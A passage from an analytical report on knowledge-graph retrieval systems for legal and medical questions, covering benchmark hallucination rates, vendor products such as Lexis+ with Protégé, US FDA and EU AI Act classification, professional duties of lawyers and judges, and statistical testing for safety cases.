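| Keywords, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| Keywords, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| Keywords, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| Embeddings, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 25.4 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| Embeddings, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Embeddings, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 25.4 |

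Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli conclude that the benchmark patterns carry over to the new questions. That is true of the small Llama model's weakness, but not of the best system's performance. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code in the benchmark, yet on the expert's questions its rate was four times as high and no better than that of Llama with embeddings. A law firm that had chosen this system for its benchmark result would have greatly overestimated its reliability on such questions.

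Most bad answers contained only one bad claim. On the GDPR benchmark, about 1.5% of the claims from GPT-5 with keyword search were hallucinated, but its answers averaged 18 claims. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in an answer would be:

1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 0.24

The observed rate was 20.1%. A lawyer who has to find the one bad claim needs this figure, not the 1.5%.

The rates also depend on how the software checks claims. The researchers report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. Every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one, so the strict rate should never be higher than the ordinary rate. But for GPT-4 with embeddings on the expert's GDPR questions, the strict rate was 18.3% and the ordinary rate was 4.2%. The two rates probably come from different checking methods, and the 4.2% in particular looks too low to be reliable.

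Systems had particular trouble with questions that contained a false premise. One benchmark question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. On the expert's questions, systems hallucinated more often on false premises than on general legal research in 10 of 12 comparisons. With keyword search, GPT-5 made no errors on the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions, but on the expert's false-premise questions it hallucinated in about 31% of answers on the GDPR and 32% on the civil code.

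The Stanford test found the reverse, with the highest accuracy on false-premise questions. The choice of questions may explain the difference. One Stanford question asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by blocking sunlight from solar panels, a claim that is easier to reject than a plausible duty under the GDPR.

This study doesn't show whether a graph would help. In Han and colleagues' comparison, graph systems did worse than text retrieval when the documents held no answer, which gives some reason for concern. Any test of a legal graph should therefore include false-premise questions. It would also need newer models, since GPT-5 was the most recent one here.

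### Lexis+ with Protégé: a graph of citations

Lexis+ with Protégé is a widely sold legal product that, according to LexisNexis, uses a knowledge graph. The graph comes from Shepard's, the LexisNexis service lawyers use to check how later decisions have treated a case. LexisNexis (2024) announced that it had integrated the Shepard's Knowledge Graph into its retrieval platform and called this GraphRAG. According to the announcement, the system uses connections between related opinions, legal taxonomies and other metadata to find relevant sources and to verify citations and the links between cases. LexisNexis lists semantic search alongside the graph on its Middle East site, so this is a hybrid system.

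The links seem to come from an established citation service rather than a language model that infers relations from judgments. If so, extraction errors like those Hu and colleagues found in their diabetes graph may be much less common here. But the 2024 announcement promises "measurably better answer quality" without giving any measurements, either an error rate for the links or a comparison of answers with and without the graph.

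LexisNexis still uses the graph to market the product. *General Availability of Lexis+ with Protégé Sets New Standard*, from February 2026, describes workflows grounded in the company's content and its legal knowledge graph. Two months earlier, an announcement by LexisNexis (2025) introduced several agents, including one that breaks a request into legal questions and others that search the web and the customer's own documents, but it did not mention a graph. With so many sources used for one answer, an outside tester would find it hard to tell what the graph contributed.

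In May 2026, LexisNexis added a citation check called Shepard's Verify Trust Markers. According to LexisNexis (2026), the software finds the citations in a text, whether a lawyer or an AI system wrote it, looks them up in the company's legal sources, and flags those it cannot verify as existing. A citation that passes the check "exists and is retrievable". LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) infers that the check cannot confirm that an authority supports the point it is cited for.

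An existence check would not have caught the *Arturo D.* error, because the cited case, *People v. Lopez*, is a real decision. The wider Shepard's service also reports a citation's status and treatment, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*. But looking up the status of *Lopez* would not reveal the error either, because the overturned case was *Arturo D.*, which the answer named without citing. Finding the error required looking up *Arturo D.* or reading *Lopez*.

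LexisNexis' own *AI Traceability* explains that a proper check should confirm not only that a case exists but also that it "says what the AI claims it says" and remains good law. In guidance from August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) tells lawyers to vet every linked citation before using it in a document, a filing or advice, so relying on the Verify marker alone would go against that guidance.

Software can attempt the harder check, but the results are mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a test of 1,300 legal excerpts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. Their best system was a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases but used no graph. It reliably caught non-existent cases. It also caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

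The agent also raised many false alarms. Its overall recall R was 84.4% and its F1 score F was 55.0%, which together imply the following precision:

P = F · R / (2R − F) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

So about six in ten of the citations it flagged were probably sound. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary briefs, where fewer than one in four citations should be faulty. Liu and colleagues attribute some failures to limited access to case texts and page numbers. LexisNexis owns a large collection of both, so it might do better, but it would have to publish a test to show that.

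### Testing the newer legal products

No independent test of the version launched in February 2026 appears to have been published. The closest is a test of its predecessor. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that LexisNexis and Westlaw sell for comparing the law of all fifty states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The reference answers came from a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor.

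| System | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI, Protégé tool | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| Best text retrieval from an earlier study | 66 | 57 | 81 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 |

Westlaw answered "yes" far too often, for instance by treating a law on child support deductions as authority to recover overpaid food stamps. Lexis+ AI made the opposite error, missing about seven in ten of the laws that existed. When the researchers queried Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

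The comparison was not entirely even. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, the academic tool that came first. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. They also found gaps in the official compilation. After they checked STARA's apparent errors by hand, its accuracy rose to 92%, but they did not correct the commercial scores in the same way. Correction would not necessarily have raised those scores, because any tool that had answered "no" about a newly discovered law would then be marked wrong.

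This test is weak evidence for or against the value of a graph. LexisNexis had announced its graph before Protégé existed, so the platform may have used it. But LexisNexis describes the Shepard's graph in terms of relations between cases, and these questions were about statutes. Afane and colleagues also note that the vendors publish few technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the survey tool consulted the graph.

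STARA is more informative about the use of links. It adds the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to the text of each provision before a language model reads it. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues got their best results with a similar method, writing a graph's relations into the documents. But the links may not explain most of STARA's lead, because the model also examines every provision that passes a keyword filter. Answering one question across fifty states takes STARA about 50 minutes, even with four tasks running at once, while vendors of the commercial tools promise a survey in minutes.

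Companies can also decline to take part in tests. Vals AI, a firm that evaluates AI products, published its first comparison of legal tools in February 2025. Lexis+ AI withdrew from the sections in that report, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters opted into the firm's legal research test in October 2025, and that a third company, vLex, withdrew before publication. vLex objected, perhaps fairly, that the test did not suit enterprise tools. But if companies can leave after a test has begun, the published scores will tend to make the remaining products look better than they are.

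Thomson Reuters has developed its own benchmark instead. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. Realistic tasks and expert reviewers are better than exam questions, but the company chose the tasks, and Alexander is its vice president for the product's reliability. Reports from practice can't replace independent tests because they don't give an error rate. For example, beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) mentions that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, but nobody counts the briefs without errors.

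### From medical studies to medical practice

Medicine has many more studies, but few took place in clinical settings. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers evaluate such systems in health care. They searched six databases and preprint servers for work from January 2024 to 14 May 2026 and found 157 studies that met their criteria. Eighty-nine dealt with answering clinical questions and 70 with decision support, and some dealt with both.

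| What the studies reported | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests only | 140 of 157 | 89 |
| Tests in a workflow, prospective tests or deployment | 17 of 157 | 11 |
| A separate test of retrieval | 47 of 157 | 30 |
| Whether the evidence supports the answer | 41 of 157 | 26 |
| Fine-grained checks against the evidence | 22 of 157 | 14 |
| Formal evaluation of safety | 45 of 157 | 29 |
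| Ratings by people | 94 of 157 | 60 |
| Agreement between those raters | 26 of 94 | 28 |
| A language model as judge | 41 of 157 | 26 |
| Measures against the judge's bias | 15 of 41 | 37 |
| Use of a graph | 27 of 157 | 17 |
| A test of intermediate results, such as retrieved paths | 11 of 27 | 41 |
| A test of how well the graph was built | 6 of 27 | 22 |

An offline test uses stored questions or records, so nobody's treatment depends on the answer. The Mayo Clinic comparison was an offline test. Such tests can rule out a bad system, but they can't show whether doctors would notice a system's errors or act on its warnings.

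The 17 studies outside that group range from tests within a clinical workflow to full deployment, and the review maps methods of evaluation without pooling results, so the 17 cannot all be counted as evidence that patients benefit. The review also covers text and graph systems together. If graphs were as common among the 17 as among all 157, about three of those studies would have used one.

More than 70% of the medical studies had no formal evaluation of safety, so a good average score could hide rare but dangerous answers. Among the studies that relied on human ratings, nearly three-quarters did not report whether the raters agreed, so a small difference between two systems may reflect which rater marked which answer.

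The last row shows the most serious gap for graphs. In 21 of the 27 graph studies, the researchers did not report evaluating the graph's construction, even though every answer drew on the graph. The error rates in Hu and colleagues' audit suggest how much this could matter. Zhao, Miao and colleagues found that checks of graph construction, handling of contradictions and safety were especially scarce in the studies closest to clinical use, where an undetected error could reach a patient.

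## Legal and professional requirements

The main US and EU rules regulate what a system is for, who uses it and whether that person can check its answers. None of them sets a standard for the accuracy of a knowledge graph, so a graph matters legally only if it affects one of these. Statutes, EU regulations and court rules are binding. Guidance explains how a regulator or professional body interprets them, but a court may interpret them differently. Proposals have no legal effect until lawmakers adopt them.

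### When decision-support software is not a medical device in the US

If software is a medical device, the FDA can require clearance or approval before anyone sells it. In 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

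1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
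4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

Software that passes can still lose the exemption if the Health Secretary finds, after public comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The FDA's current interpretation of the criteria is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. Under the first criterion, the FDA treats genetic sequence files as patterns and any photograph that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. A doctor who types in a mutation from an authorised test, as in Song and colleagues' rare-disease questions, is probably entering ordinary medical information. Software that read the patient's sequence file or examined a photograph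 of the patient's face would be a device.

The FDA does not address whether it would apply the second criterion to a graph or to the guideline behind it. The agency interprets "other medical information" as information that someone has independently verified as accurate, reliable and "not omitting material information". A published guideline easily meets that description, but a graph extracted from it may not. For example, the triple about caution with diuretics in hyperuricaemia omitted the guideline's contraindication for gout, which is surely material.

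The third criterion has caused the most dispute. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed it if it gave a risk score, a time-critical recommendation or only one option. The law firm King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that these conditions had no basis in the statute. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. This enforcement policy is weaker protection than the statutory exemption, because the FDA can withdraw it without a change in the law.

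The leniency also has limits that could affect graph systems. In a related example, about software that summarises a radiologist's findings, it no longer applies if the software bases a diagnosis on information that can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. To distinguish between diseases, MedRAG relies on symptoms that a language model added to its graph, so its developers would probably have to check each of these symptoms against a textbook or guideline before they could rely on this policy.

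All of this applies only to software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The Mayo Clinic's system for questions after surgery would therefore be a device if its answers went straight to patients.

### Can a doctor review a graph path?

The fourth criterion is relevant to the claim that graphs make answers traceable. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the intended users and patients, identifying the inputs, describing the method and its validation in plain language, and pointing out missing patient data. Users should also be able to identify and obtain the underlying sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. Developers may take another approach if it lets the professional review the basis for an answer.

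Suppose a system warns against combining adagrasib and simvastatin and displays only the path that joins the two drugs through the enzyme CYP3A.

An oncologist can follow the reasoning in the path, but cannot see who classed adagrasib as a strong inhibitor, when they did so, or whether the source made an exception. Because the oncologist cannot check these facts, the path would probably fail the fourth criterion.

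The closest FDA example is a tool that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The FDA classes it as a device for two reasons "taken together": users cannot get the full study reports, and the tool does not identify either the studies that best match the patient or considerations such as label warnings. So the example does not show that a missing source alone would make a tool a device. For software that uses drug labelling, the FDA advises developers to display the source prominently and give users access to current information. It suggests that drug-interaction alerts link directly to a source such as DailyMed, the US government's collection of drug labels.

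A developer could argue that a path is enough, because the statute refers to the "basis" of a recommendation and never mentions source passages. That argument is reasonable if every triple cites the exact label and section it came from, so that a doctor can look them up, but not for a bare path. The FDA also warns against overloading users with information. A short path with each passage one click away would meet both concerns.

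A path that did not produce the answer is a harder problem. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the model often gave the graph's answer when it was true, but not after the researchers had changed it. The FDA classes a tool for mammogram follow-up as a device partly because doctors cannot see which key variables influenced its recommendations. A path that the model ignored arguably leaves doctors with the same problem, but the FDA's guidance contains no test for detecting such a path.

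The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the fourth criterion, even with good citations, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check them. The agency also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

### When the EU treats a system as high-risk

In the EU, diagnostic software remains subject to the medical device rules even if a doctor can check its sources. Under Rule 11 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three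 classes, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess the manufacturer or its product before sale.

The classification also matters under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which builds on these product rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that medical software is high-risk under Article 6(1) if the AI system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product requires third-party assessment. A class IIa diagnosis aid meets both conditions. The adagrasib tool would probably be high-risk in the EU, whereas the FDA lists drug-interaction checkers among its examples of software that can fall outside device regulation.

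AI systems for courts become high-risk by a different route, through Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The European Commission published its draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

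Under the draft, a tool that finds judgments by keyword or area of law is a search engine and normally not high-risk, but one that analyses the facts of a case and selects the relevant articles and precedents is high-risk, even if it does not recommend a decision. Using a graph does not affect the classification. Siddig and colleagues' system searches German codes using a court's statement of facts, so a version built for judges might count as high-risk even though no language model writes an answer.

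The boundary is less clear for searches in ordinary language. The Commission treats these as a narrow procedural task when they are part of a public case-law database, but a judge could paste the facts of a case into one and get much the same precedents as from a high-risk tool. The classification may then depend on the provider's stated purpose.

Point 8(a) does not cover software for the parties' lawyers, because they do not act on the court's behalf. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a judge's final say does not by itself make a system low-risk.

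### What the AI Act requires, and from when

For high-risk systems, the duties most relevant to a graph are these:

| Duty | Main requirement | What is unclear for a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify, reduce and test for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Whether every update to the graph needs new tests |
| Data (Article 10) | Use training, validation and testing data of suitable quality | Whether the duty covers a graph that the system only searches |
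| Logging (Article 12) | Record relevant events automatically | Whether logs must include the retrieved triples and the graph's version |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias | Whether a displayed path must be the real basis of the answer |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach and declare a suitable level of accuracy, and resist errors and attacks | Whether to measure the accuracy of triples as well as answers |

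The data duty in Article 10 leaves the largest gap. As amended in 2026, it applies to training, validation and testing data if the developer trains a model, and only to testing data if not. LegalGraphRAG's language models take facts from its graph when a question arrives, so the graph is arguably not training, validation or testing data. CLAKG trains a neural network to predict links in its graph, so its graph is training data. Article 10 could therefore cover a wrong triple in CLAKG but not the same triple in LegalGraphRAG. The accuracy and risk duties would still apply to both systems, but they do not specify how to check a graph.

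Hospitals and courts also have duties as "deployers" under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a diagnosis aid can become a provider itself and take on much heavier duties.

Most of this does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

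| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including assistance to judges | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Union exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly, but the exemption does not mention updates to a knowledge source. An update can make a graph much less reliable, as Hu and colleagues' diabetes graph showed, without any change to the software's design. A provider could argue that such an update is only new content, while a regulator could argue that it changes how the system behaves.

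Two other parts of the amendment could help with graphs. The first requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This would probably cover a licensed graph, but suppliers of public components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The second lists codes for the technologies that a notified body may be competent to assess, including one for "expert and knowledge-based systems" and another for generative AI. A graph-augmented system arguably needs an assessor competent in both.

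The AI Act's duties for medical products will apply in addition to the device rules, which already require manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The July amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent protection, and sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for specifying these cases. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The July amendment moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

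### What lawyers must check

US lawyers must check their citations whether or not AI produced them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support in existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies its model conduct rules to generative AI, covering competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision of staff, among other duties. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets the rules that bind its lawyers.

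According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for trusting it. This advice looks too lenient, because Magesh and colleagues found frequent errors in such tools, and the Luxembourg study showed that good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

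In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them in their work. A citation graph can speed up that check by leading the lawyer to a later judgment. The lawyer still has to read that judgment, because a correct link between two cases does not show that either supports the argument.

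Courts can hold every lawyer on a filing responsible. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing AI-invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, avoided a fine after explaining that he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors. Sanctions can also end a case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed such sanctions and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

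### What judges may delegate

Under guidance updated in October 2025, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The guidance advises them not to use AI tools to research new information that they cannot verify independently. In 2025, California's Judicial Council adopted a rule that requires state courts that allow generative AI to have a policy on its use. The policy must require people to take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors. A separate, non-binding standard covers judges' use of AI when deciding cases.

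China's Supreme People's Court is more favourable to AI in judging. Its 2022 opinions on AI in the judicial field, which are court policy rather than statute, encourage courts to use AI for tasks such as finding relevant laws and similar cases. But they also state that AI must not replace the judge, however advanced it becomes. Its output can serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible for the decision, and users can decline the system's help at any time. The opinions also call for systems whose reasoning reviewers can explain, test and verify, which would be a good basis for demanding an audit of the graph.

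### A diagnosis aid in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a system similar to MedRAG for patients with long-term back pain. A doctor enters the symptoms, and the system returns a ranked list of diagnoses, the features that distinguish them and the passages supporting each feature. Small changes to this product alter its legal position in the US much more than in the EU:

| Version | United States | European Union |
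|---|---|---|
| Ranked list with source passages, for doctors | Probably not a device | Class IIa or higher, and high-risk |
| The same list with bare graph paths | Probably a device | The same |
| Also analyses the patient's MRI scan | A device | The same |
| Warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | A device | Probably class IIb or III, and high-risk |
| Gives its diagnosis directly to patients | A device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules | Class IIa or higher, and high-risk |

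In the US, the first version could reach the hospital without any outside body having reviewed its error rate, so the hospital would have to decide what evidence to demand. It should pay particular attention to features that a language model added without a source, since these weaken the claim that a doctor can review the basis of the diagnosis.

In the EU, the manufacturer needs a notified body's certificate now, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to the product until August 2028. These duties may never apply if the manufacturer sells the system before then and does not significantly change its design, unless the system is intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals.

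The Medical Device Regulation allows hospitals and other health institutions to make devices for their own use without a notified body, provided that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs and they satisfy other conditions. A system built this way might also fall outside the high-risk category, because it does not need third-party assessment, but it would be just as exposed to errors in the graph as a commercial product.

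### A charge-recommendation tool in a court

Suppose a criminal court in an EU country adopts a tool based on LegalGraphRAG. The judge enters the facts, and the tool recommends a charge and cites the relevant article of law and similar cases. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission assesses connected components as one system if their combined output influences the decision, so the tool's developers could not avoid the high-risk category by describing the first of its three agents as a search engine.

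The duties would apply from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 if the tool was already in use and its design had not changed significantly. Article 27 would also require the court to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

The tool makes human oversight difficult because it does not display the articles it rejects. If its Auditor agent wrongly removed the article on fraud, the judge would see a well-supported argument for theft and nothing about fraud, and so could not overrule the rejection. Article 14 does not explicitly require a list of rejected articles, but meaningful oversight would need one, along with the checklist answer that led to each rejection.

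In many legal systems prosecutors choose the charge, and the same software could have a different status in their offices. Under the Commission's draft, prosecutors normally fall under the law-enforcement part of Annex III, and whether they also count as judicial authorities depends partly on their independence. The law-enforcement list covers uses such as evaluating evidence and predicting offending, but not recommending a charge. A tool that recommends charges to prosecutors who do not count as judicial authorities might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its errors could affect the same defendant.

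The developers tested LegalGraphRAG on Chinese cases. A court in China could use the tool as a reference, but judges would have to decide for themselves whether to adopt its recommendation. In the US, no federal agency reviews court software before use the way the FDA reviews medical devices. A California court would have to rely mainly on its own AI policy and on the judge's checks. None of these rules specifies how often a recommended charge must be right.

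### Should regulators demand more proof before sale?

One argument for stricter premarket proof is that there is too little voluntary evidence. Few medical studies test the graph itself, some companies have withdrawn from independent tests of their products, and buyers rarely have the access or staff to run their own tests. The US exemption also relies on a doctor's review, which works best for errors visible in the sources. Even a careful doctor may not notice that a contraindication is missing from the graph.

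Opponents point to cost and delay. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the Commission's 2025 proposal reports that an evaluation of the EU device rules found safer and more transparent products, but also "high and often disproportionate compliance costs and delays". Heavy costs favour large companies and could push doctors towards general chatbots that no regulator has assessed for medical use and whose answers may be harder to trace to a source.

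Premarket proof also goes out of date quickly when guidelines and statutes change. If every update to a graph needed new approval, doctors might have to work with an old warning while the new one awaited review. US law partly solves this problem for devices with predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA approves in advance the kinds of change a manufacturer may make and how it will test them. A plan for a graph could allow routine additions but require expert review of any change to a contraindication or dose.

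The argument for more proof is therefore strongest for products whose errors a user cannot see, such as safety checks that treat a missing link in the graph as a sign of safety. It is weaker for a tool that finds a current drug label and displays the relevant passage, because the doctor can check the answer in seconds. The FDA's fourth criterion partly reflects this difference, but it applies to what the software displays, so a product with an incomplete graph can meet it.

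## Technical evidence needed before and during use

Before relying on a graph-augmented system, a hospital, court or law firm needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its claims need to be specific enough to test, and "the system is accurate" is too vague. A hospital could test whether the system misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous combinations among the drugs the hospital prescribes to adults. A law firm could test whether fewer than one in 1,000 answers present a reversed judgment as good law.

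### The NHS standards as a model

In England's National Health Service (NHS), the clinical risk management standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The main documents are a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it, and a safety case report.

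It makes sense for the supplier and the hospital to divide the testing of a graph system. The supplier can test how well its software extracts triples, but it can't know which abbreviations the hospital's doctors use or how much time they have to read sources, so the hospital has to test the system under those conditions itself. If the hospital also adds its own guidelines to the supplier's graph, it becomes responsible for the resulting triples and should audit them as a manufacturer would.

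The standards set out a process but no threshold that a system must meet. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. Its focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch. Health and care bodies currently need only "have regard to" the standards, but future versions are likely to make compliance compulsory. The consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

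### Hazards at each stage

A hazard log for a graph-augmented system could start with the entries below. The organisation should set a pass mark for each measure before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

| Stage | Hazard | Test | Measure | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Medical: a withdrawn dosing guideline. Legal: a repealed article with no end date | Compare the collection with publishers' current lists | Share of required documents present and correctly dated | Block the affected topics until someone corrects the collection |
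| Graph | Medical: a triple on diuretics omits the exception for gout. Legal: no link joins a reversed judgment to the appeal | Experts compare triples with passages and look for facts nobody extracted | Precision and recall for each type of relation, counting lost conditions as errors | Correct the triples and recheck others of the same type |
| Question linking | Medical: "MS" leads to morphine sulfate instead of multiple sclerosis. Legal: "Article 17" leads to the wrong code | Use real questions, including abbreviations and typing errors | Share of terms linked to the right node | Ask the user which meaning is right |
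| Retrieval | Medical: the search omits adagrasib's effect on CYP3A. Legal: it returns today's law for an old offence | Remove or change a deciding fact and ask again | Share of deciding facts found; share of unanswerable questions declined | Search the original text, or abstain |
| Answer | Medical: the model states a dose that no passage gives. Legal: it presents a party's argument as the ruling | Experts check every claim against the passages | Share of answers with a harmful error | Withhold the answer and refer the question to a person |
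| Human review | Medical: a doctor approves a dangerous prescription. Legal: a judge signs a ruling with an invented quotation | Give reviewers simulated cases with planted errors | Share of planted errors caught, by severity | Change the display, add a second reviewer or restrict the use |

These tests help to locate a fault, but they don't replace a test of the whole system, because failures compound across stages. If five stages each work 98% of the time, all five may work together only about 90% of the time. The organisation therefore also needs to measure how often the system's final answers to realistic questions are wrong.

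### How much testing a claim needs

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If n independent cases produce no errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 250 cases, the bound is about 1.2%. A system that really made errors at that rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without one. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases, and more if the test finds an error:

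| Upper bound to be shown | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Even a bound of 0.1% leaves room for 100 errors a year in a system that answers 100,000 questions.

Small subgroups need their own confidence intervals. In the Mayo Clinic study, the text and hybrid systems each answered 15 of 20 emergency questions correctly. The 95% interval, by Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 53% to 89%, so either system's true failure rate on emergency questions could be nearly half. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side of 75% would require around 290 emergency questions.

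The formulas apply only if the cases are independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Asking 250 questions 12 times each does not give 3,000 independent cases, and 3,000 questions that all depend on the same 50 triples are not independent either, because one wrong triple could affect dozens of answers. Developers also cannot count questions they used to tune the system.

If an expert needs five minutes to check an answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours. That is a lot for one law firm, but a supplier could spread the cost across many customers, who would then each need a smaller local test. It also makes sense to spend most of the expert's time on questions where an error could do serious harm.

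### Weighting errors by harm

An overall error rate treats a wrong page number and a missed contraindication as equally bad. A weighted score can separate them:

H = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the rate of one type of error and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose that, per 1,000 answers, system A makes 20 minor errors, while system B makes three minor errors and misses two contraindications. System B has the lower error rate, but if a minor error has a weight of 1 and a missed contraindication a weight of 50, A scores 20 and B scores 103.

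The weights are matters of judgement, so clinicians or lawyers should set them before they see the results. A weighted total can hide a few disastrous errors among many good answers, so the safety case should set a separate limit for the worst types of error, such as a missed contraindication or a missed appeal deadline.

*CuraView* cites a study of clinical summaries by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and rated 44% of these as critical, or about 0.65% of all sentences. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%. A test only for false statements would miss these omissions.

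### Automatic checks and their limits

Software can check every answer, which experts can't afford to do. For legal text, Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, extract separate graphs from the source passages, the question and the answer. They then calculate two shares:

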